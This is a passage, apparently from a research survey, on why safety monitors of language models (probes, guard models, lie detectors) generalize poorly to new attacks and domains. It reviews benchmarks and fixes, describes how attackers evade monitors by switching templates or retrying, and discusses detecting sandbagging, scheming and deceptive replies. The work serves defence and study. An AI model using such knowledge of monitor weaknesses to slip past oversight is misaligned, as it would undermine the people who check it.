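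Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues obtained in-distribution scores by training a second model on a mixture that included test-domain examples. They then scored it and the original model on the same test domains. Comparing one model's scores on new examples from the training domains with its scores on the test domains can mislead, because the test domains may simply be harder. Wheat, for instance, grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count however the model was trained. The cell and land-use rows use the two-model comparison.

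Monitor studies need a similar check, because part of a monitor's drop in performance on a new kind of lie or attack may come from harder cases rather than the shift. Yoo and Skapars checked this by training probes directly on their target datasets. Those probes did well, so most of the drop in their study came from the shift.

WILDS also overstates how much a typical shift hurts performance, because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that caused large drops. They left out several candidates, such as product reviews from new categories and later years, because performance fell only modestly. In another excluded dataset, on police stops, accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the worst-performing groups did not help, so the shift did not cause the differences.

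Shifts can also compound. On the satellite images of land use, the gap between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. A monitor that handles Indonesian chats and English agent logs may therefore still fail on Indonesian agent logs.

An average over domains can hide the ones where a model fails, and some methods look better when judged on their worst domains. Eastwood and colleagues measured the loss on each of the 48 test cameras. With ERM, the median loss was 0.76, but a tenth of the cameras had a loss of about 2.73 or more. Their quantile method, set to a probability of 90%, reduced these figures to 0.63 and 1.81. On a dataset of molecules, its average loss was about the same as ERM's, but its loss in the worst domain was 10.8, compared with 16.0 for ERM. These two datasets have hundreds or thousands of training domains, which few developers of monitors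 can match.

### Drift over time and unlabelled data

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 methods on data that change gradually over the years. Models were trained on earlier data and tested on later data in six tasks, including classifying news headlines and predicting which patients will die in hospital. ERM lost between 4 and 18 points. IRM, group DRO and CORAL need separate domains, so the researchers treated overlapping windows of time as domains. The last column is for a model that continued training on each new period in turn.

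| Task | ERM, familiar period | ERM, later | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths (AUROC) | 0.909 | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.780 | 0.634 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 56.5% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 62.2% |
| News headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| Field of a research paper | 53.8% | 45.9% | 35.8% | 39.1% | 42.3% | 50.3% |

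The three methods did better than ERM at predicting hospital deaths, but ERM's AUROC on that task varied by about 0.09 between runs. On research papers, they were 4 to 10 points worse than ERM, while continued training was 4 points better, probably because it gives the most recent data more influence. This is a reason to update monitors regularly with recent attacks, at least when attacks change gradually.

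WILDS 2.0 adds unlabelled data to WILDS to help models adapt to a shift, but unlabelled data do not remove the problem of shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation methods on Waterbirds, the hair-colour photographs and Colored MNIST, with very few unlabelled examples from the target domain. Most existing methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's explanation is that methods such as domain-adversarial training align the shortcut across domains, as also happens in the example with intent and format. Its own method, which instead trains for a range of plausible target distributions, beat ERM by 38.9, 49.5 and 6.6 points.

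### What pretraining changed

Most of the newer gains on DomainBed come from starting with a better model. Recent methods begin with CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether the methods had improved too.

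Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar each test image's vector was to the vector of its correct label, and split DomainBed's five natural datasets by this alignment score. They discarded images with very low scores, many of which were mislabeled, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as written text. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained model with different methods. CLIPood, the best single method in the comparison, averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

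| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

ERM is now easy to beat. On average, fine-tuning with it made the pretrained model worse, and CLIPood was 12.6 points better than ERM. But the methods that do much better either stay close to the pretrained model or average the weights from several stages of training, and CORAL was still no better than ERM.

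Pretraining explains much of the remaining variation. CLIPood's accuracy was 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. About half of that drop is because the poorly aligned images are harder, since even the model trained on the test domain lost 15.2 points. The rest suggests that fine-tuning on other domains cannot make up for what the model didn't learn in pretraining. The gap was clearest on poorly aligned wildlife photographs, where CLIPood scored 19.9% and the model trained on the test domain scored 83.2%.

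Web-scale pretraining also makes it doubtful that the test domains are unseen. Teterwak and colleagues found evidence of the test domains in LAION-400M, the web dataset used to pretrain their model, and they cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that such contamination substantially affects domain generalization results. However, the similarity between a test image and its closest match in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. The alignment score predicted it much better, so learning to connect such images with the right label seems to matter more than having seen them.

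The older finding still holds without web-scale pretraining. Napoli and Borin compared thirteen training objectives for recognizing activities such as walking from phone sensors, in more than 410,000 experiments. The alternatives rarely beat ERM consistently. Changing the architecture gave the clearest gains of any single change, but combinations of objective, architecture and pretraining often did better than any one alone.

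### Can these benchmarks detect a shortcut?

ERM may also do well because using shortcuts lowers a model's accuracy on few of the benchmark datasets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that across many models and training settings, accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If this pattern always held, developers could ignore shortcuts and train the model that is most accurate on familiar data.

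Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with this pattern cannot test whether removing shortcuts helps, because such a test needs a shift that makes the shortcut harmful. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* specifies that the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse in the test domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. When either happens, accuracy on familiar data no longer strongly predicts accuracy on the new domain.

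The example with intent and format shows why. Suppose a monitor follows format in a share $m$ of its decisions and intent in the rest, and format agrees with the label with probability $r$ in the test domain. Its accuracy is

$$\text{training: } 0.80 + 0.10\,m \qquad\qquad \text{test: } 0.80 + (r - 0.80)\,m$$

At deployment, $r$ is 10%, so each point of training accuracy that a monitor gains by relying on format lowers its deployment accuracy by seven points. If a benchmark's test domain has $r = 85\%$ instead, relying more on format makes a monitor more accurate in both training and testing. Test accuracy then rises linearly with training accuracy, ERM scores best, and a method that successfully removes the shortcut appears harmful.

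Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS against their conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that many of the image datasets failed, while the toxic-comment data did contain harmful shortcuts. It gives a medical example of what the failing datasets miss. A model that seemed to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

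The rising line can also result from pooling. Suppose 95% of a test set is ordinary traffic in which format predicts the right label 90% of the time, and 5% is a new style in which it does so 10% of the time. A monitor that follows format scores 86% overall and beats one that follows intent, although it gets 90% of the new-style texts wrong. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets like this. They found some, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Such a search will turn up some subsets by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the subsets are large and their examples share a theme.

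Tests that do include a harmful shortcut tend to be too simple because most of them, including Waterbirds, contain only one, as *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out. Monitoring data probably contain several, and IRM in particular needs more training domains for each additional shortcut.

### ERM as a baseline for monitors

ERM's success in DomainBed depended on conditions that monitoring data often lack. A sketch in DomainBed can show any of several kinds of object, so ERM can't predict the label just by recognizing that the image is a sketch. When each training dataset contains only one class, ERM can learn to identify the source instead of the class and then fail on new sources, as Wang and colleagues' probes did.

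IRM and group DRO, with datasets as groups, do not solve this problem either. ERM may therefore remain hard to beat on such data even though it works badly. A benchmark that only ranked the methods would not show its poor performance.

The choice of measure could change how the methods rank. DomainBed reports accuracy, but a monitor's operator also needs few false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful texts follow bell curves centred on 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and all the scores rise by 0.5 in a new domain.

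| Measure | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy with equal classes, threshold 1.5 | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| False positive rate, threshold 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.4% |

Accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, but the monitor raises more than three times as many false alarms. A method that kept the scores of harmless text stable across domains would help an operator, but here it would raise accuracy only slightly and AUROC not at all. DomainBed's results cannot show whether any of the methods keeps those scores stable.

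Small differences between methods are also hard to detect when attacks are rare. If a developer has 50 attacks from a new domain and a monitor catches 60% of them, the standard error of that recall is about 7 points. Most of the methods in DomainBed were within 2 points of ERM. A developer who tried IRM on such a test set and saw recall rise by 5 points would have little reason to think IRM had helped.

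### Choosing between monitors

Model selection is likely to matter at least as much for monitors as it did in these benchmarks. Napoli and Borin estimated how much better their models would have been if they had used the test domain to decide when to stop training. Using the training domains instead recovered 53% of that gain when the new domain was another dataset, but only 26% when it was a different phone position on the body. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing among probes with different initializations.

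DomainBed and WILDS had different results on how to select a model. In DomainBed, validating on the training domains worked better than holding one of them out. In WILDS, validating on separate, unseen domains worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because the domains in WILDS are more numerous and more alike. A company with dozens of similar products is closer to WILDS, so it could reserve a few of them for validation. If a company has only three or four sources of attacks, reserving one removes much of the variety in training, and the reserved source may be a poor guide to the next attack.

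Single-class datasets make this kind of validation awkward, because a probe can get perfect accuracy on an entirely malicious dataset by flagging everything, and AUROC is undefined without harmless examples. Developers can leave out malicious and harmless datasets together, set the threshold on harmless examples from the remaining datasets, and measure recall and the false positive rate separately. Among the settings that stay within the false-positive limit, they can then keep the one with the highest recall.

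Probes take little compute to train once the activations are stored, so a developer can try thousands of settings and is more likely to pick a bad one that scored well by luck. If the validation set has two examples of a rare attack, a monitor that guesses at random catches both a quarter of the time, and among 20 such monitors the chance that at least one does is 99.7%. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, where the smallest groups were this size, validation scores were consistently too high and sometimes led to the wrong choice of hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited their oracle to 20 queries per method, partly because unlimited access to test data would make the results meaningless. A developer who keeps returning to the same small set of attacks needs a similar limit.

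A probe's layer is one of the settings to choose. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that classifiers on earlier layers often generalized better than ones on the last layer. Even without data from the target distribution, they often performed nearly as well as a last-layer classifier retrained on such data. However, changing layers did not help Wang and colleagues' probes, and a single-class training set would mislead a probe on any layer from which it could identify the source.

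### What the language model already knows

Teterwak and colleagues' results are the closer comparison, because probes and guard models both start from a language model with far more pretraining than the networks in the original DomainBed study. A lie detector or guard should do best on cases that the underlying model already understands. Developers could test this by first prompting that model without further training. They could then split their test cases by whether it gets them right and report the monitor's results on each part separately, as Teterwak and colleagues did with images.

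Contamination is a risk here too, because public collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests are on the web. A language model may have been trained on the test prompts, along with discussions of why they are harmful. A guard's score on such a collection may then overstate how well it would do on a new attack.

A probe can fail even when the model understands the cases, because the probe also has to find the right information in the activations. Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of the harmful requests that the model could recognize. Better pretraining of the model would not have fixed the probes, because they had learned from their training data to rely on other information.

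Training a probe leaves the language model's weights frozen, so it cannot cause the forgetting that made fine-tuned CLIP models worse than the original. Because the weights don't change, averaging them with the pretrained weights would do nothing. Martin and Roger found that fine-tuning can damage guard models in a similar way, so weight averaging could suit those models.

Methods that align domains can change less when the representation is frozen, and they may not align unseen domains. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many methods made features similar across the training domains but not for unseen ones. So even if a developer finds that a monitor's features no longer show which training dataset an example came from, features from a new dataset may still differ.

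### Familiar scores and adaptive attackers

Scores on familiar data poorly predict how monitors do on unfamiliar data, at least for the monitors that have failed most badly. Wang and colleagues' probes were all nearly perfect on familiar datasets, so the tiny differences between them could hardly predict which would do well on new ones. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' policy augmentation helped only on unseen policies.

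The link may be stronger for shifts that change only the surface of a text. Wiryadi's probes for high-stakes conversations performed almost as well when the test data changed language, and a probe that is more accurate in English would probably also be more accurate in Indonesian. But a monitor's developers cannot assume the next shift will be of this kind when attackers influence it.

In all of these benchmarks, the test data doesn't change in response to the model. Animals don't change their appearance to evade a classifier, and Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that change gradually. If attackers discover that a certain template triggers a monitor, they can stop using it within a day. In the running example, a monitor that relies on format then misses every attack, however accurate it was the day before, while one that relies on intent still catches 80% until the attackers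 learn to disguise their intent too.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a monitor catches 90% of attacks and attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it, and can then reuse the one that worked. Average recall over a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor measure of how long a monitor would withstand repeated attempts.

Even comparing two monitors fairly is difficult under these conditions. Attacks developed against one monitor exploit its weaknesses, so a second monitor can look better against them only because its weaknesses are different. To compare training methods fairly, testers would have to attack each resulting monitor separately, with equal time and information.

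## What happened when these methods were tried on monitors?

In direct tests on monitors, methods that reweight the training data or look for features shared across domains have improved detection on unseen data by a few points at most, and some have made it worse. Fomin ran the broadest test, applying seven methods to probes for malicious prompts. The best method raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75. But the training data violated the assumptions of several methods, so those methods might do better on data that meets them.

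### Accuracy on a dataset left out of training

The 18 datasets contain 105,000 prompts in total and cover four kinds of attack: direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and attempts to extract a secret such as a password. The harmless prompts include office emails and ordinary instructions. The main monitor is a linear probe on the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

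In ordinary cross-validation, which splits every dataset between training and test data, this probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5. The official test sets for six of the datasets did not reveal the problem, because they came from the same sources as the training data. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on them.

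The total conceals large differences between datasets. The table shows some of the results for the Llama probe, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Malicious prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of tools | 98.9% | |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% | |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% | |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 42.8% | |
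| Enron | Office emails | | 17.4% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | | 0.4% |

A method could work well on one model and fail on another. The probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks. A more flexible classifier did not solve the problem, since a two-layer network on the Llama activations had an AUROC of only 0.841.

Leaving out one dataset can also understate the problem when a similar one stays in the training data. Accuracy on direct harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out together.

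Thresholds explain part of the drop. The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 probes, one for each dataset left out, and the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. A harmful prompt in one dataset can therefore score below a harmless prompt in another, even if the probes rank the prompts within each dataset correctly. Moving the common threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848, although Fomin found that threshold using the test results. The probes also ranked prompts poorly within some datasets, with an AUROC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections hidden in emails, code and tables.

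Even with these losses, the probe caught certain attacks better than some existing monitors. At a 3% false positive rate, it caught 60.4% of injections hidden in outside material, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard did better on direct harmful requests, which its developers trained it to detect, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 63.9%.

### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tested six of the fixes on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

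| Fix | What it does | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains features that hide the dataset | +0.4 points, unstable across seeds |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Reweighting by size | Weights each example by 1 / (size of its dataset) | −1.0 points |
| Milder reweighting by size | Uses the square root of the size instead | −0.5 points |
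| Reweighting by category | Gives attack categories equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Class balancing | Gives harmful and harmless examples equal weight | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 points overall |
| Zeroing shortcut features | Removes features whose weight depends on one dataset | +0.7 points |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from the 8.4-point drop in AUROC. But accuracy on each of the six datasets with official test sets was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when that dataset was left out of training, and a gain of less than one point is small compared with most of those losses. The class-balancing result is uninformative because the original probe already balanced the classes.

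Domain-adversarial training changed accuracy more on individual datasets than overall. It raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA and lowered it by 9 on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. Fomin found no setting that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds.

Zeroing features requires a way to identify the shortcuts. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Each feature $j$ has a weight $w_j$ in the probe trained on all the data and a weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ in the probe trained without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

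$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the weight. With a cutoff of 0.5, 22 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Gemma and 14 of the top 50 on Llama counted as shortcuts. The number depends strongly on the cutoff. On Llama, it ranges from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

The small gain on Gemma did not recur on Llama, where removing the 14 shortcuts lowered mean AUROC by 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features carrying the same information made up for the loss, and so does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Such redundancy is a problem for any method that removes shortcuts one at a time.

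### Do the dataset and the harm share directions?

Subspace projection did worst of the seven methods, lowering accuracy by 1.75 points when it removed the 16 directions that identify the dataset. To test whether removing any 16 directions would do similar damage, Fomin removed 16 random directions in each of ten trials. Accuracy changed by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions that subspace projection removed. This fits Fomin's finding that dataset information and safety information partly overlap, since removing one then damages the other.

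The projection raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, though both datasets contain injected instructions. LLMail makes up nearly a tenth of the prompts, so if the total weights datasets by size, the gain there raised the total by about two points and the other datasets together lowered it by nearly four. The gain on LLMail may have come from removing information about email format. The probe could have learned from the 10,000 harmless Enron emails to treat that format as a sign of safety.

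The overlap may come more from the choice of data than from the language model. Most of the datasets contain only one class, so a direction that separates malicious datasets from harmless ones also separates malicious prompts from harmless ones. This would happen even if the model represented dataset and harm along perpendicular directions. A better test would be to find dataset directions within the malicious prompts and within the harmless prompts separately, then remove only those.

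Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, studied a case in which the direction for harm and the direction for the dataset are the same vector. He trained probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and each probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Removing the dataset direction would therefore remove the probe's entire direction.

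Schwarz tested these probes on five models using 70 pairs of synthetic requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorized investigation. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the original kind of data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. With thresholds set on the original data, the probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones.

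The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well for all of them. When Schwarz chose the threshold using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23 to 33%.

Training directly on matched pairs recovered the distinction on all three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and the original training data had not forced the probes to use it. This result favours changing the data over removing directions, at least when each class comes from a separate source.

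### What the seven fixes leave open

Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and does not claim that domain-adversarial training would fail at every setting. Two of the other fixes achieved little even though they used data from the test dataset, which a developer would not have. The classifier behind the projection learned to recognize all 17 datasets, and the retention scores also used all of them.

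The experiment's most serious limitation is its use of datasets that contain only one class, because neither hiding the source nor reweighting whole datasets can be expected to work on them. The theory of these methods therefore predicts most of the disappointing results, and the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if every source contained both classes.

The gap also appears on test sets that mix both classes. It averaged 12.5 points on five of these, after Fomin excluded BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are malicious. But these probes were also trained on single-class datasets. Training probes only on mixed datasets would show how much of the gap the single-class ones cause.

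Fomin's seven methods did not include two of the best known, invariant risk minimization and full group DRO. Invariant risk minimization would probably have failed too, because of the single-class sources. The reweightings Fomin tested used fixed weights based on dataset size or attack category, and there is no reason to expect these to match the weights that group DRO would find. Fomin also did not test groups that combine class with a suspected shortcut, such as malicious prompts in email format.

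All the fixes also worked on fixed activations. The results may not apply to guard models, whose representations change during fine-tuning.

### Invariance training for a monitor of reasoning

*SIFT*, the monitor of written reasoning, provides a direct test of invariant risk minimization. Its training combines this method with domain-adversarial training, and the researchers tested the system with each part removed in turn. When trained on data from four language models and tested on other models, the full system had an AUROC of 0.65. This fell to 0.61 without invariant risk minimization, 0.62 without domain-adversarial training, and 0.60 without the transformer, an ordinary part of the network.

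A plain logistic regression on the last layer's activations did almost as well as the full system when both were trained in the standard way.

| Detector | Familiar data | New reasoning tasks | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

SIFT's score drops less between familiar and unfamiliar data, but mainly because it starts lower. Its clearer advantage is consistency. Changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing, altered it in 10% of cases, compared with about a quarter for logistic regression and 21% for SIFT without invariant risk minimization.

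SIFT gives no verdict on 51% of cases, and these tend to be the harder ones. When it had to give a verdict on 70% of cases, its combined score for consistency and sensitivity did not differ significantly from a simpler detector's. Averaging several copies of the simpler detector, trained with different random seeds, also removed most of SIFT's advantage.

Some of the numbers in *SIFT* conflict, so they should be read with caution. One table gives an AUROC of 0.68 for transfer between models, while another gives an average of 0.58. The paper also attributes over 80% of all the detectors' instability to random seeds, but its breakdown supports this for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, the share is about 30% or less.

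### Choosing components for a deception probe

Selecting part of the activations can help far more than any of Fomin's fixes if the selection is good. Yoo and Skapars restricted a deception probe to a few principal components, and it came within about 0.02 AUROC of a probe trained directly on the harder insider-trading data and within about 0.04 on sandbagging. The method's usefulness to a developer depends on what information the selection needs.

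The best results came from a greedy search that used labelled target data. Yoo and Skapars started with no components and chose from the 100 components along which the roleplay activations varied most. At each step, they added the one that most improved the probe's AUROC on part of the target dataset, and they stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. They then tested the probe on the rest of the target data.

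The search is useful for diagnosis, but a developer would have little reason to run it. The harder insider-trading dataset has 255 clearly labelled examples, so each search used about 200 of them. Anyone with that many labels could train a probe on them directly and get a slightly better result.

The searches also found no single set of components that works for every kind of deception. Five components were selected for more than one target, but none were selected for all three. The selections for the two insider-trading datasets shared no components. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a similar pattern for truth. With the general directions removed, most of the remaining ones worked well in their own domain but were at chance in others.

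Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight roleplay examples with the highest activations and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception in other settings. They told it to give low scores to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

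| Target | All activations | Components chosen by the judge | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (harder set) | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Using the 19 highest-variance components worked much less well on both targets, so the improvement did not come simply from giving the probe fewer inputs.

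Several of the useful components separated denial or vague, defensive language from specific detail. This contrast fits the case of a trader hiding the use of inside information. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer may not deny or hedge anything, which could explain why the judge helped less with sandbagging.

The judge needed no target labels, but it supplied knowledge that the roleplay data lacked about which contrasts are likely to matter elsewhere. The evidence is also narrow, because Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset with 231 clearly labelled examples. They chose the layer based on earlier work that had compared layers by cross-domain performance. Still, automated judgements improved AUROC by 0.175, which is large enough to justify repeating the test on other monitors.

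### An earlier test on reward models

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reward models trained on examples people can check would also judge examples people can't check well. The models chose which of two responses followed an instruction better. Like a safety monitor, a reward model classifies another model's outputs, though these were meant to recognize instruction-following in general.

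The researchers built 69 shifts between a training dataset and a test dataset, then selected 15 varied ones on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. In one, the better response was always the shorter one during training and the longer one during testing. In another, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a reward for doing it, such as $100, and the fine-tuned model often preferred the response that disobeyed.

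Clymer and colleagues compared seven ways of adapting a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their main measure is

$$\frac{S - Z}{T}$$

where $S$ is the adapted model's accuracy on the test dataset and $Z$ is the accuracy of simply choosing the response the original model finds more probable. $T$ is the best accuracy they reached with training data from the test domain. Matching that accuracy on all 15 shifts would give an average of 48%.

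| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Average gain on the 15 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |

Mass Mean Shift, which uses the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses, was the best method overall, but no method was consistently best across the shifts. It achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and its accuracy was close to or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. Schwarz's probes also used a difference of averages, so this design does not prevent probes from learning shortcuts when the training data contain them.

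GENIES could not test most domain-generalization methods. Each shift has only one training dataset, so invariant risk minimization and domain-adversarial training have no differences between domains to use. Clymer and colleagues also restricted data augmentation to avoid changing the shifts they wanted to study. Several other ways of adapting a model did not solve the generalization problem in their tests.

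Training on a few examples from the test domain often had more effect than changing the method. In most of the shifts examined, replacing 6 of about 650 training examples completely changed how the model generalized. One exception was the preference for short responses, which persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it.

### The 2026 lie-detection competition

In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), teams competed to build lie detectors for language models that the organizers had induced to lie in different ways. Nineteen teams submitted detectors in July. One track allowed access only to conversations with the suspect model, and the other also to its activations and output probabilities. The final ranking was to be based on a hidden test set, so detectors had to handle data their developers had not seen.

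Neither of the two leading teams appears to have used an invariance method. EleutherAI, a research organization that led for most of the month, used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then listed the factual claims in the reply and decided whether any were false or misleading. This detector had a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the public leaderboard, and a version that also used the suspect model's internals reached 0.945. A team called SAIN overtook both scores on the last day, with about 0.95 and 0.97. According to EleutherAI, SAIN used extensive prompting and a fine-tuned model trained on another model's outputs. The other 17 teams may have used different methods.

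EleutherAI evaluated around 290 detectors, including more than ten linear probes, and had little success with the probes alone. After the competition, the team tested five of them on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each worked very well on some datasets, but on at least one other it gave honest replies significantly higher deception scores than lies. The final entry used one probe, and only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

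The judge's success depended partly on the kind of lie. Many of the competition's lies were false statements about the world, which a second model can check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, to which the suspect always gave the same reply, that it did not know. Half of these replies were false, because the suspect had answered those questions correctly five times out of five. Judges from three model families still separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, probably by using their own knowledge as a guide to the suspect's. A judge cannot use this method when an agent lies about something only the agent has seen, such as the result of an experiment it ran.

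## What can be done about domains that training did not cover?

Developers can flag inputs that look unlike the training data, reset a monitor's threshold using recent traffic, or use unlabelled traffic to choose between classifiers that fit the training data equally well. Only the first method works without data from the new domain. In the main test on monitors, flagging unfamiliar inputs raised recall by a few points but also flagged almost all harmless text in a new language.

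### Detecting a domain and generalizing to it

A monitor has to separate harmful from harmless texts in a new domain, while an out-of-distribution detector only has to recognize that the domain is new. These goals can conflict. A monitor that gives a request the same score in English and Indonesian generalizes well because its features ignore language, but those features can't be used to detect that the language is new.

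Li, Lu and colleagues measured this conflict in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), using an image classifier and a method called outlier exposure. The method adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on them. It improved detection of new kinds of object in most tests, but accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) reports the same trade-off for many detection methods and proposes one that avoids it.

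Whether a monitor should generalize to a new domain or just detect that an input comes from one depends on the domain. It should generalize to a new language or template, because the same requests are harmful there. For a kind of attack that resembles nothing in the training data, detection may be more realistic. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes a similar definition of detection, covering only inputs to which a model can't or shouldn't generalize.

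A separate detector for unfamiliar texts lets a system pursue both goals. The system flags a text if the monitor's score is high or if the text looks unfamiliar. It can then send unfamiliar texts to a human or a larger language model. These texts can include new attacks that a cascade would miss because the probe gave them a confidently low score.

### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such a combination. Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure new to them, so the researchers trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven types of failure. A language model checked samples of the training data for these failures. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of them, and most of those flags were mistakes.

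Four of the seven test sets in the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark have unfamiliar prompts. These sets contain jailbreaks, false claims about tools, hidden tool calls and insecure code. The other three have familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses, in which the assistant schemes to avoid detection, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control the user.

One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, to the guard's last-token activations on safe training conversations. The distance of a new conversation with activations $h$ is

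$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation is from the mean of safe conversations, relative to how much safe conversations vary in that direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A conversation that is 10 units from the mean on only the first feature has a distance of 1, while one that is 10 units away on only the second has a distance of 10.

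The other detector uses perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. A model that gives every token in a text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10 on it. The team fine-tuned a language model to predict safe training conversations one token at a time, then measured its perplexity on new conversations.

The guard's score and the detector's score are on different scales, so Feng and colleagues joined them in a weighted sum:

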